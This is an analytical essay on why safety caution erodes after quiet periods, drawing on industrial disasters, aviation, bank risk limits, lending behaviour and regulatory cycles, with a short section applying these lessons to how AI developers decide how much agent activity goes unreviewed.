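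Managers may also have little personal reason to keep safeguards in place. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow's observation that catastrophes are so rare that any one group of managers faces little risk from them, even if the risk to society is large. A manager who cuts a safeguard gets the savings this year and will probably have moved to another job before anything goes wrong. Such a manager might judge the danger accurately and cut the safeguard anyway, so complacency isn't the only possible explanation. But people sometimes ignore safeguards even when they are the ones in danger. The same article says the astronaut Mike Mullane stayed on the shuttle's upper deck to watch re-entry through the windows, although the checklist required him to be in his seat below.

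The Bhopal disaster of 1984 fits Rasmussen's model well but the complacency explanation badly. A leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in India killed at least 2,000 people. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, argue that the plant had been moving for years towards a state in which almost any unusual event could cause an accident. The plant was losing money, and its managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable. But a leak had killed a worker there less than three years earlier, so the plant had not had a long quiet period. Financial pressure can lead managers to weaken safeguards even when a recent accident has reminded people of the danger.

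### A loop that hides its own effects

In *Archetypes for organizational safety* (2006), Karen Marais, Joseph Saleh and Nancy Leveson tried to turn such stories into a general theory. They described six patterns of organisational behaviour that often lead to accidents, and drew them as feedback loops, in which a change eventually strengthens or weakens itself. In one pattern, technology improves faster than people's understanding of its dangers. In another, a successful safety programme reduces incidents so much that people stop paying attention.

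Marais and Leveson also describe how organisations that seem safe move money from safety to performance. If some of that money had paid for finding problems, the result is a loop:

1. A year passes without a serious incident, and managers conclude that the system is safe.
2. They move staff and money from safety to production.
3. The system runs harder, so near misses become more common.
4. Fewer people are looking for near misses, so the organisation finds a smaller share of them.
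5. The number on record falls, managers conclude that safety has improved, and they make another cut.

Suppose that near misses rise by 10% a year, while each cut reduces the share that staff find by a quarter.

| Year | Actual near misses | Share found | Near misses on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 2 | 110 | 45% | 50 |
| 3 | 121 | 34% | 41 |
| 4 | 133 | 25% | 34 |

After three cuts the danger has grown by a third, but the records show an improvement of more than 40%. The managers in this example are following the data, and would probably stop cutting if they knew how many near misses their staff had failed to find. An organisation can estimate the number missed by planting harmless faults and counting how many its staff catch. If staff catch the usual share and near-miss reports still fall, the improvement is probably real.

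Reporting depends heavily on what happens to the people who report. Marais and Leveson describe a period when the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity if they reported near-collisions. The number of reports tripled, then fell to about a sixth when the agency withdrew the immunity. The actual number of near-collisions is very unlikely to have changed that much. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding workers for being accident-free can also encourage them not to report accidents. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argues that some organisations repeat old disasters because they have no effective system for learning from the smaller incidents that come first.

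Backup equipment can hide faults in a similar way. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a main relief valve and a spare. An operator ordered the main valve to open, and a light came on that was meant to confirm it had. But the light showed only that the valve had power, and the valve was still shut. Thinking it was open, the operator did not open the spare, and the system exploded. The engineers had trusted the spare so much that they never checked the light's wiring.

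These loops are hypotheses about causes. We cannot learn from them how fast protection declines, or how often something stops the decline before an accident. For that we need records covering many years.

### Floods, drugs, bridges and shuttles

Some of the best data come from flood insurance, because people decide every year whether to keep it. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) found that the number of policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell back to its old level after about nine years. In communities that stayed dry but had seen the flood on local television, the increase was about a third as large. A homeowner who remembered the area's whole flood history would have little reason to react so strongly to one flood, or to lose interest so soon afterwards. Gallagher found that the pattern fitted a model in which people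 update their beliefs sensibly but forget old floods, or never knew about them.

The same thing happened faster after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) reported that new flood insurance policies rose by 53% nationwide in the year after the storm. By 2008, new purchases had fallen back to their earlier level, and a third of existing policyholders had cancelled.

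Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) that drug companies concentrated on safety after a serious error with a drug. The companies' attention then gradually shifted back to innovation, which made another serious error more likely, and the cycle began again. This is close to what we would expect if companies grow complacent when nothing goes wrong. But drug companies exist to develop new drugs, and patients lose out when that slows down, so some of the shift back may have been a reasonable correction to an overreaction.

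The much longer record of bridge failures suggests a slower cycle. In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major failures had occurred roughly 30 years apart.

| Bridge | Year of failure | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 |
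| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | 30 |

Sibly and Walker argued that engineers begin cautiously with a new type of bridge. As it succeeds, they make it longer and lighter, until an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges becomes large enough to destroy one. At Tacoma Narrows that effect was the wind. Thirty years is also about the time one generation of engineers takes to replace another, so those who remembered the original reasons for caution may have retired. The engineers kept using methods that had worked on earlier bridges, so their safeguards fell behind the new designs even if nobody loosened a rule.

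The regular 30-year spacing depends on which collapses count as major. A bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, fell in 1876 and killed about 90 people, and the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia fell in 1967 and killed 46. Including these two would break the pattern. The evidence for the mechanism therefore comes more from the engineering history of each bridge than from the interval between collapses.

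The commission on *Challenger* criticised cuts to safety and quality staff at NASA's headquarters and at the centre responsible for the boosters. NASA then set up a new safety office, but staff numbers fell again in the 1990s. According to the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the shuttle programme's total workforce, including people who did not work on safety, shrank by 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 2000 an independent team had already warned NASA not to accept risks solely because of past success.

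A piece of foam that came off during launch led to the loss of *Columbia*. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster, according to ScienceBlog. *Columbia* also flew at a time when NASA staff were reporting few near misses. The business scholar Peter Madsen found that reporting at NASA improved when leaders backed up their talk about safety with action. That fits the feedback loop, but politics is another explanation for the staff cuts. After the Cold War, successive governments squeezed NASA's budget while the agency had a space station to build. The 17 years without a lost shuttle may have made the cuts easier to defend without causing them.

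### How aviation stayed alert

Commercial aviation is the strongest counterexample. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that a passenger boarding a flight in 1968–1977 had about a one in 350,000 chance of being killed. By 2018–2022, the chance was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times smaller. If success always made organisations careless, the risk should have stopped falling long before then.

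Airlines and regulators have counteracted the loop in several ways. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. People who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Reports go to NASA rather than the FAA, so pilots do not have to confess to the agency that could punish them. The system provides a steady supply of reports about problems, even in years without a crash.

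Aviation also has an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which answers to neither the FAA nor the industry and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues recommend it as a model for AI. In 1998, the American government and the aviation industry set a target of cutting the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. They used data on precursors as well as crashes to choose which dangers to tackle, and reported a reduction of 83% by 2008.

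Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). The airlines became safer after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses whose danger was less obvious. Airlines thus seem to share the weakness that the laboratory experiments found in individuals.

From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later found that staff in such organisations constantly think about failure, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank. In one well-known story, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a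 tool on the deck. The officers diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they publicly praised the sailor for reporting the loss.

Critics doubt how far these lessons extend. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that this research confuses reliability with safety. A component can do what its designers specified and still cause an accident, as the Air Force's indicator light did. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the conclusions apply poorly to complex, high-risk systems. A good record may also be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined American control of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), expecting it to be a favourable case for high-reliability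 theory. In the archives he found a series of near misses that the public had known little or nothing about.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor data caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had given this software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing employees carried out much of the safety work on the FAA's behalf, and that FAA managers overruled their own engineers when they objected. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. But Boeing was also in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, so the case does not isolate the effect of a good safety record.

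The FAA also reacted slowly to the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. It was the first major crash of an American airliner in almost 16 years. In existing records, investigators found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had not acted on this pattern. A reporting system works only if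 somebody is responsible for looking for trends and has the power to change the rules.

### How common is drift?

*Challenger*, *Columbia*, Bhopal and the 737 MAX are famous because they ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases for the quality of the records, and acknowledge that these show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Suppose investigators study all 20 disasters in an industry of 1,000 organisations, and find that 18 of the organisations had loosened their safeguards beforehand. To judge whether loosening was to blame, they would also need to know how many of the other 980 had loosened theirs. If about 90% had, the figures would give no evidence that loosening made disaster more likely.

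| Organisations that loosened | Disaster rate if they loosened | Disaster rate if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 18 in 600, or 3% | 2 in 400, or 0.5% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 18 in 900, or 2% | 2 in 100, or 2% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 organisations had disasters, and investigators found that 18 of those 20 had loosened their safeguards. If 600 of the 1,000 had loosened them, those organisations were six times as likely as the rest to have a disaster. If 900 had, they were no more likely than the rest. The investigators would write the same 20 reports in both cases, so the reports alone can't show whether loosening safeguards raises the risk. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people who know that a disaster happened will search the files for warnings, and most large organisations have some. Studies of high-reliability organisations have the opposite flaw, since researchers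 picked those organisations for their good records and rarely checked whether others with the same habits had accidents.

In *A Qualitative Systematic Review on the Application of the Normalization of Deviance Phenomenon* (2023), Nejc Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies from industries including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Recurring themes included pressure to produce, a culture that tolerated shortcuts, and an absence of bad consequences. Barkett and colleagues infer from the review that these dynamics come from managing risk under competitive pressure, whatever the industry.

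The review's 33 studies give good reason to think that normalisation of deviance is not peculiar to NASA and can happen in many industries, but they are much weaker evidence that it usually does. The review covers studies that applied the concept, and researchers are more likely to apply it where they already suspect that standards have slipped. The review also can't separate the effect of a quiet period from that of production pressure, because the two usually occur together.

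The studies of flood insurance, drug companies and airlines are more useful for estimating how often caution fades, because they follow whole groups over time, including those that had no disaster. They also suggest that how quickly it fades varies a good deal. Flood insurance take-up returned to normal after about nine years in Gallagher's data and about three years after Katrina, while the airlines' safety kept improving.

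## Why does risk-taking in finance grow in calm times?

Banks keep records of every loan and loss, so economists can track how caution changes in good and bad years more closely than safety researchers can. They have found that lenders and investors often take more risk when times are calm. There are at least three possible reasons. People may wrongly believe that the danger has shrunk. Their measures of risk may rely on recent data, so a calm period loosens their limits even if nobody's opinion changes. Or they may fear losing business to less cautious rivals. Only the first is complacency, but many studies don't separate it from the other two.

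### Three kinds of borrower

The best-known theory comes from the economist Hyman Minsky. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by how well their income covers their debts. A hedge borrower can pay both the interest and the principal (the sum borrowed) out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not the principal, and needs a new loan when the old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower cannot even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling something. The name comes from the swindler Charles Ponzi, but such a borrower may be honest, like a builder who has no income until the flats sell.

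Suppose that three companies each owe 100, and that 10 of this falls due this year.

| Borrower | Yearly income | Interest at 5% | Interest at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 20 | Pays all 15 due | Pays all 19 due |
| Speculative | 8 | Pays the interest, needs a new loan for 7 of the principal | Falls 1 short on the interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower |
| Ponzi | 3 | Borrows 2 to pay the interest | Borrows 6 to pay the interest |

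An economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers can absorb a rise in interest rates. One with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify the effects, because companies that cannot pay their debts have to sell assets, and if many sell at once, prices collapse. Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity move an economy from the stable condition to the unstable one without any outside shock, because the good years themselves produce the fragile borrowers. He wrote that lenders to a Ponzi borrower lose their "margin of safety".

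The 1992 paper doesn't fully explain why lenders go along with this. It describes bankers who seek profit by inventing new kinds of lending and who lend on the basis of expected profits, but it mostly asserts the drift towards fragile borrowing. It doesn't distinguish lenders who have become too optimistic from lenders who see the danger and still want the business.

### A risk limit that loosens by itself

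Risk-taking can grow even if every banker stays as cautious as before, because of how banks measure risk. A common measure is value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a bank will rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at the 99% level, the bank should lose more than that on about one day in a hundred, but the figure doesn't indicate how much more.

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, examined a simple rule, under which a bank keeps enough equity to cover its value-at-risk. Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. The rule sets a ceiling on how much the bank can hold:

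maximum assets = equity / (value-at-risk per dollar of assets)

| Situation | Equity | Value-at-risk, share of assets | Maximum assets | Assets per unit of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5% | 200 | 20 |
| After a calm period | 10 | 4% | 250 | 25 |
| The estimate returns to 5% | 10 | 5% | 200 | 20 |
| The same, after a 1% loss on assets of 250 | 7.5 | 5% | 150 | 20 |

When calm lowers the bank's risk estimate from 5% to 4%, it can borrow 50 to buy more assets, bringing its total to 250. When the estimate returns to 5%, it must sell 50, a fifth of its assets, into a falling market where other banks are following the same rule. If the bank also takes a loss, it must sell much more. A 1% fall in the value of its assets loses it 2.5, a quarter of its equity. With 7.5 of equity left and the estimate at 5%, it can hold only 150, so it must sell 97.5 of its remaining 247.5.

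The lost equity alone would have lowered the ceiling from 250 to 187.5, and the higher risk estimate lowers it by another 37.5. Samiri (2024) models the same effect in bank lending. When banks expect more borrowers to default, a value-at-risk limit pushes them to reduce their leverage (assets relative to equity), so credit falls by more than the loss of equity alone would cause.

Nobody in this example has become complacent, since the bank estimates that its chance of failing is the same at every stage. Adrian and Shin show that a bank's creditors might impose such a limit on its chance of failing to stop it gambling with their money, but add that the rule could have other explanations.

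The weakness is in the estimate, which banks calculate from a window of past data. Suppose a bank averages its last three yearly readings, which are 7%, 4% and 4%. The estimate is 5%. A year later, after another reading of 4%, the 7% drops out of the window and the estimate falls to 4%. The bank can now grow by a quarter, although the latest year was no calmer than the one before.

To see whether banks behave like this, Adrian and Shin studied the published accounts of eight large American banks, including Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers. Measured risk stayed low and stable from 2001 to early 2007, then rose sharply during the financial crisis. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the banks' average leverage fell by more than five times its usual variation before the crisis. Meanwhile, the ratio of value-at-risk to equity hardly changed, as the rule predicts.

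The banks' own risk estimates also lagged investors' expectations by about six months. The volatility that investors expected, judging by the price of options on the banks' shares, peaked in December 2008, while the banks' value-at-risk per dollar of assets peaked in June 2009.

This is better evidence that banks cut back when measured risk rises than that they expand when it falls. Leverage rose only slightly before the crisis. The rule predicts that halving measured risk doubles leverage, but the estimates across five investment banks imply an increase of only 30–40%. Some growth in lending is also reasonable in good times, because more projects are worth funding.

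### Do calm years come before banking crises?

Data from a much longer period support Minsky's claim more directly. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) compared monthly stock-market returns for 60 countries, going back to 1800 for the United States and Britain, with a list of 259 banking crises. For each country, they estimated a slow-moving trend in volatility (how much share prices jump around), using only information available at the time. They tested whether five years of unusually low or high volatility made a crisis more likely to begin, after allowing for income, inflation, public debt and political institutions.

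Long spells of volatility below its trend predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. A 1% fall in volatility below its trend raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01%. Both figures appear to be percentage points. If so, the effect is large, because a typical rich country has about a 2.7% chance of a banking crisis each year, or one crisis every 37 years.

| Years of low volatility counted | Rise in the probability of a crisis |
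|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64% |
| 2 | 0.68% |
| 5 | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.84% |

The effect was strongest at five years and somewhat weaker at ten. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that it takes a few years of calm to change what people expect, but that after a long time calm becomes normal and stops encouraging extra risk. The simplest version of the complacency explanation instead predicts that people keep taking more risk as long as nothing goes wrong.

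Shorter data sets made it possible to check what happened in between. In 37 countries since the 1960s, a 1% fall in volatility below its trend was associated with a 0.73% increase in unusually high credit. In 31 countries since the 1980s, it was associated with a 0.63% increase in unusually high leverage. People therefore seem to borrow and lend more after calm periods, as both Minsky and the value-at-risk mechanism imply.

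However, the result depends on a long and varied history. Danielsson and colleagues found no link before the First World War, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006. They put this down to a shortage of crises, since more than half of those countries had none. Someone who studied only modern rich countries up to 2006 would therefore have missed the pattern just before the worst crisis in decades.

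We can't tell from the study whether calm changed people's beliefs or their risk measures, because it has no data on either. But banks widely adopted value-at-risk only in the 1990s, so the formal version of the rule can't explain the earlier part of the post-war record.

### Do lenders and investors forget?

If people become less cautious because they forget, risk-taking should depend on their own history, not just on the state of the economy. Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, tested this using more than 200,000 yearly observations of American banks from 1980 to 2000. They defined each bank's last bust as the year in the past ten when it had set aside the most money for bad loans, relative to its total lending.

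Each year since the bust added about 0.53 percentage points to the growth of a bank's business lending. After five years, lending was growing 2.65 points faster, a large increase compared with the average growth rate of 6.5%. The effect remained when Berger and Udell controlled for everything that affected all banks in the same year, so a national boom cannot explain it. They also found it in both decades and in banks of every size.

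Banks may lose knowledge in several ways during good years. Experienced loan officers leave or are promoted, and their replacements have never seen a wave of bad loans. Those who stay get out of practice at spotting trouble. A bank's internal reviewers judge loan officers largely by how many of their loans fail. Hardly any loans fail in good years, so reviewers find it harder to tell good officers from bad ones.

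However, the data do not measure memory itself, and faster lending is only indirect evidence of lower standards. The evidence on prices is weaker, since small banks charged about a quarter of a percentage point less for risk after five good years, but large banks charged about the same as before. Senior managers at large banks did not report easing their standards as time passed. Their loan officers may have relaxed without the managers intending it, or standards at those banks may not have slipped much. Berger and Udell also point out that managers might notice the problem and tolerate it, since stricter lending rules would drive away good customers along with bad ones.

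Households show a similar pattern over a much longer time. Malmendier and Nagel, in *Depression Babies*, used surveys of American families from 1964 to 2007 to test whether people who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to own shares. They calculated the average return since each person's birth, and estimated from the data how much weight to give recent years. They compared people surveyed in the same year, and adjusted for age, income and wealth.

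In an earlier version of the research, which Gorman (2009), in *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, summarises, the difference between very good and very bad experience was worth 10.6 percentage points in the chance of owning shares. Only 28.5% of households owned any. (Very good and very bad here mean the 90th and 10th percentiles.)

The memory of a crash fades slowly. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that the 2008 crash should have lowered share ownership by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds and 3 points among 60-year-olds, who had lived through more good years. For someone aged 30 in 2009, the crash makes up 6.7% of the total weight given to past experience. That weight falls to 3.8% by age 40 and 1.7% by age 60. By comparison, flood insurance take-up returned to normal within about nine years of a flood.

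Bad years for shares also put people off shares but not bonds, and vice versa. If AI developers learn in the same way, an accident involving one kind of danger may do little to make them careful about another.

In a later study, *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that Germans raised in the West were more likely to own shares if they had lived through stronger economic growth. But they did not find this among people raised in communist East Germany.

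It also isn't clear that experience affects risk-taking by changing beliefs. The 2011 version of *Depression Babies* reports that people with bad experiences are more pessimistic about future returns, which suggests that it does. But in an experiment reported in *What makes depression babies different* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2024), participants changed how much risk they took without any discernible change in their expectations or their taste for risk. The near-miss experiment with the simulated Mars rover had a similar result.

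### Competition for borrowers

The American subprime mortgage boom provides the best evidence on competition. Subprime loans go to people with poor or short credit histories. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) analysed more than 50 million mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006 in 387 metropolitan areas. During those years, subprime loans grew from 9% to 20% of new mortgages.

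Their main measure of lending standards was the share of applications that lenders rejected. They compared areas with typical differences in the number of applications, the number of competing lenders and the rise in house prices. (A typical difference here is one standard deviation.)

| Typical increase in | Change in subprime rejection rate | Change in prime rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 4 points lower | Higher |
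| Competing lenders | 3 points lower | No significant change |
| House-price growth | 2 points lower | 1 point lower |

Existing subprime lenders also rejected fewer people as new lenders gained market share. The newcomers could borrow more cheaply, at an average of 2.7% against 2.9%, and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that local lenders had to lower their standards to compete. Areas where applications had grown fastest later had the sharpest rise in missed payments.

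Lenders could have behaved this way without misjudging any single loan. A bank normally has to worry that an applicant has come to it because another bank rejected them. In a boom, more applicants are new to every bank, so this is less of a worry, and careful screening may cost more than it saves. Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez showed in a 2006 model that each bank can then reasonably stop screening, even though the banks together end up with worse loans and a greater risk of a crisis.

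The study does not include applicants' credit scores, so some of the fall in rejections could reflect better applicants, although the results held when the researchers adjusted for income, loan size and other characteristics. New lenders may also have chosen areas where standards were already falling. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven's published version (2012) puts more emphasis on the growth in demand for credit, and adds that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to loan size relative to income. The research also does not isolate the effect of calm, because it compares places where the market was growing at different speeds, not places that had gone for different lengths of time without losses.

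### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should show up in a different place.

| Cause | Who should take more risk | Closest evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken beliefs | People and firms whose own losses lie furthest in the past | Berger and Udell; Malmendier and Nagel | Lost skill, or a change in behaviour without a change in belief |
| Backward-looking measures | Every firm that uses the measure, once bad years drop out of the data | Adrian and Shin | Creditors who demand the same cuts for other reasons |
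| Competition | Firms that face new or cheaper rivals | Dell’Ariccia and colleagues | New lenders choosing areas where standards were already falling |

The evidence that people come to underestimate risk in calm times is weaker than the popular version of Minsky's theory suggests. Experience clearly affects risk-taking, but researchers disagree about whether it does so by changing beliefs. Danielsson and colleagues favour over-optimism as an explanation for their results, but a bank that strictly followed a value-at-risk rule would produce the same pattern even if it were not over-optimistic.

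The causes can also reinforce one another. Suppose one bank's risk estimate falls first, which lets it offer cheaper loans. A rival whose managers still remember the last crisis has to match the offer or lose customers, so they may make loans they believe are dangerous.

A remedy for one cause of growing risk-taking may do nothing about another. Reminding staff of past disasters won't help if their risk limit is calculated from only three years of data. Using more years of data won't help a bank losing customers to a reckless competitor that ignores such limits. That bank may need a rule that binds both of them, which is one argument for the capital buffers that regulators introduced after 2008.

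### What carries over to AI

Risk limits based on recent experience have a fairly close parallel in AI. Suppose a developer lets AI agents work without human review as long as it expects no more than ten harmful actions a month. If its records show five harmful actions per 100,000 sessions, it can leave 200,000 sessions a month unreviewed. If the measured rate falls to four after a calm period, the same arithmetic the bank uses lets the developer leave 250,000 sessions unreviewed, even if nobody is complacent. If the true rate then returns to five, the developer should expect 12.5 harmful actions a month, and would have to put 50,000 sessions back under review to get down to ten.

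The example is invented, but developers already rely on past experience, as Anthropic does when it cites its record with earlier models. Staff can decide how much weight to give that argument. A fixed formula would not let them adjust the weight, and it would keep using data from old models after new ones had replaced them.

AI developers also have a measurement problem that banks largely avoid. A bank can read much of its risk from market prices, which it would still see if it cut half its risk staff. A developer has to look for harmful actions to count them, so reviewing less can make the danger seem smaller, as it can with near misses. A developer can avoid this by choosing sessions to review at random and dividing the number of harmful actions it finds by the number of sessions it reviewed, rather than by all sessions.

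Fading memory and competition do not depend on credit markets either. If a developer doubles its safety team in the year after a serious incident, half the team will have no experience of the incident, even if nobody has left. A developer that loses customers to a rival with fewer safeguards must choose between loosening its own standards and losing more business, much as mortgage lenders did in 2005.

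But finance has a feedback loop that AI safeguards seem to lack. Easy credit pushes up house prices, which makes borrowers look safer and lets them borrow more. In a crisis the process reverses, and each forced sale lowers the value of what other banks hold. If an AI developer puts 50,000 sessions back under review, it has to pay for the reviewers, but it doesn't make anyone else's agents more dangerous. Minsky's account of how a boom turns into a crash is therefore a poor guide to how a serious AI incident would begin.

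The lack of forced sales in AI also has a disadvantage. Creditors who think a bank has become too risky can refuse to renew their loans to it, which may force it to cut back within days. Most people an AI system might harm have no contract with its developer and nothing to withdraw. A developer that loosened its safeguards in a quiet period could therefore keep them loose long after the danger had returned, unless its customers, insurers or a government made it tighten them.

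## Do financial rules and supervision also loosen in good times?

Financial rules and supervision often loosen in good times, although written rules follow the cycle less closely than the theory predicts. Studies of famous financial booms describe governments that deregulated during the boom and tightened regulation after the crash. But in 21 economies since 1995, regulators loosened rules mostly during crises, when banks needed relief. The cycle is easier to see in supervision (examining banks and pressing them to fix problems), which can weaken even when the rules don't change.

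### How the cycle is supposed to work

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a crash, a few politicians organise an angry public and win a sweeping new law. Regulators then implement it half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and legislators eventually cut the law back.

The decline begins when the public loses interest while the banks' lobbyists keep working. Coffee borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, well-organised groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Suppose a rule costs each of ten banks $100 million a year and saves each of 300 million people $10 a year. The public gains $3 billion a year and the banks lose $1 billion, but hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $10, while each bank has good reason to hire lobbyists.

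Preventing a crisis also wins few votes. Coffee calls the prevention of system-wide risk a "political orphan". Pension funds and unions normally speak up for investors, but they may side with the banks against limits on risk, because those limits can also reduce lending and jobs.

Recent success then makes the rules look unnecessary. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (McDonnell, 2013) attributes this partly to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent and vivid events, which regulators and politicians share with everyone else. A politician might also deregulate too much without misjudging the danger. In the model in *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters how competent they are.

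Financial oversight can weaken even when no rule is repealed. Gerding, in *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation*, lists subtler changes, such as granting exemptions, enforcing rules less and declining to apply them to new products. Firms also obey the rules less in a bubble, because the profit from breaking them is immediate and any punishment comes later.

The theory is little help in predicting when a particular rule will weaken, because a cycle seems to last anywhere from a few years to a century. After the South Sea Bubble, a British share-price bubble that burst in 1720, Parliament banned the creation of joint-stock companies without its approval, and the ban lasted until the next bubble in 1825. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) adds that the American laws passed after the 1929 crash survived largely intact for about 50 years, but Congress and regulators began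 to cut back the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 crisis, within a few years. *The Financial Regulatory Cycle* (Cunha, 2020) finds three long cycles in the United States since 1776, with smaller ones inside them.

Ideally, regulators would tighten rules and supervision in booms. McCoy's *Countercyclical Regulation and Its Challenges* (2015) calls this idea the most important breakthrough in years in dealing with booms and busts, but warns that its supporters have paid too little attention to the legal and institutional obstacles. McDonnell considers several ways to dampen the cycle, including rules that tighten automatically and officials whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. He doubts governments will ever get the timing right, because doing so "mostly exceeds our political and cognitive capacities".

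### Ten booms and their aftermath

The broadest historical evidence comes from *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), which studies ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble to the 2008 crises in the United States, Ireland and Spain. In almost every case, the government weakened rules or supervision during the boom and overhauled them after the crash. In the modern cases other than Spain, most of the deregulation came in the five years before the crisis.

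Governments often subsidised credit while advocating free markets, and politicians and bankers grew closer. In Spain, regional politicians helped run savings banks that financed a housing boom. In 2003, the central bank began to voice concern about a bubble, but the government did not want to deal with it before the 2004 election. After the crash, Spain barred elected officials from the savings banks' governing bodies and moved the savings banks' banking business into new commercial banks supervised by the central bank.

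Sweden's banking crisis in the 1990s fits the pattern least well. Sweden had lifted old restrictions on banks, but its supervision had not decayed, which Dagher attributes to good governance and low corruption.

Staffing figures partly support the idea that supervision loosens in good times. The number of people working for American financial regulators jumped during the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s. It then fell almost continuously, returning to its mid-1980s level by the mid-2000s, at the height of the housing boom. It rose again after 2008. Some of the decline was reasonable, because agencies had hired many of the extra staff to deal with failed banks and no longer needed them. In Japan, the Ministry of Finance, which supervised the banks, lost staff during the boom of the 1980s.

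In Ireland, by contrast, spending on central bank staff rose throughout the boom, even as the government openly promoted "light-touch" regulation. Dagher concludes that staffing may be a poor guide to how strict supervisors are. A large staff told not to interfere might achieve less than a small one with political support.

Dagher picked these ten episodes because they ended in spectacular crashes, so, as with the famous industrial disasters, we can't tell from them how often governments deregulate without a crash following. The episodes were also booms, when people could profit from looser rules. A government might leave its rules alone through a long calm period without a boom.

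### A record of 1,281 rule changes

Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026), in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, avoid the problem of picking famous crashes by counting changes to bank rules in 21 economies, nearly all of them rich. To measure the size of each change, they had a large language model judge which of two tightenings, or two loosenings, had affected banks more. They converted these judgments into scores, much as chess federations rate players from their games. Each country's stringency index starts at zero in 1995, rises with each tightening and falls with each loosening.

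The country figures add up to 947 tightenings and 334 loosenings, and tightenings outnumber loosenings in all 21 countries. Most of the big tightenings followed the 2008 crisis, especially in 2013–2016, when countries adopted the Basel III international bank standards. Loosenings clustered during the crises of 2007–2008, 2011–2012 and 2020. Another cluster, in 2000, seems partly to reflect a technical reform in the euro area.

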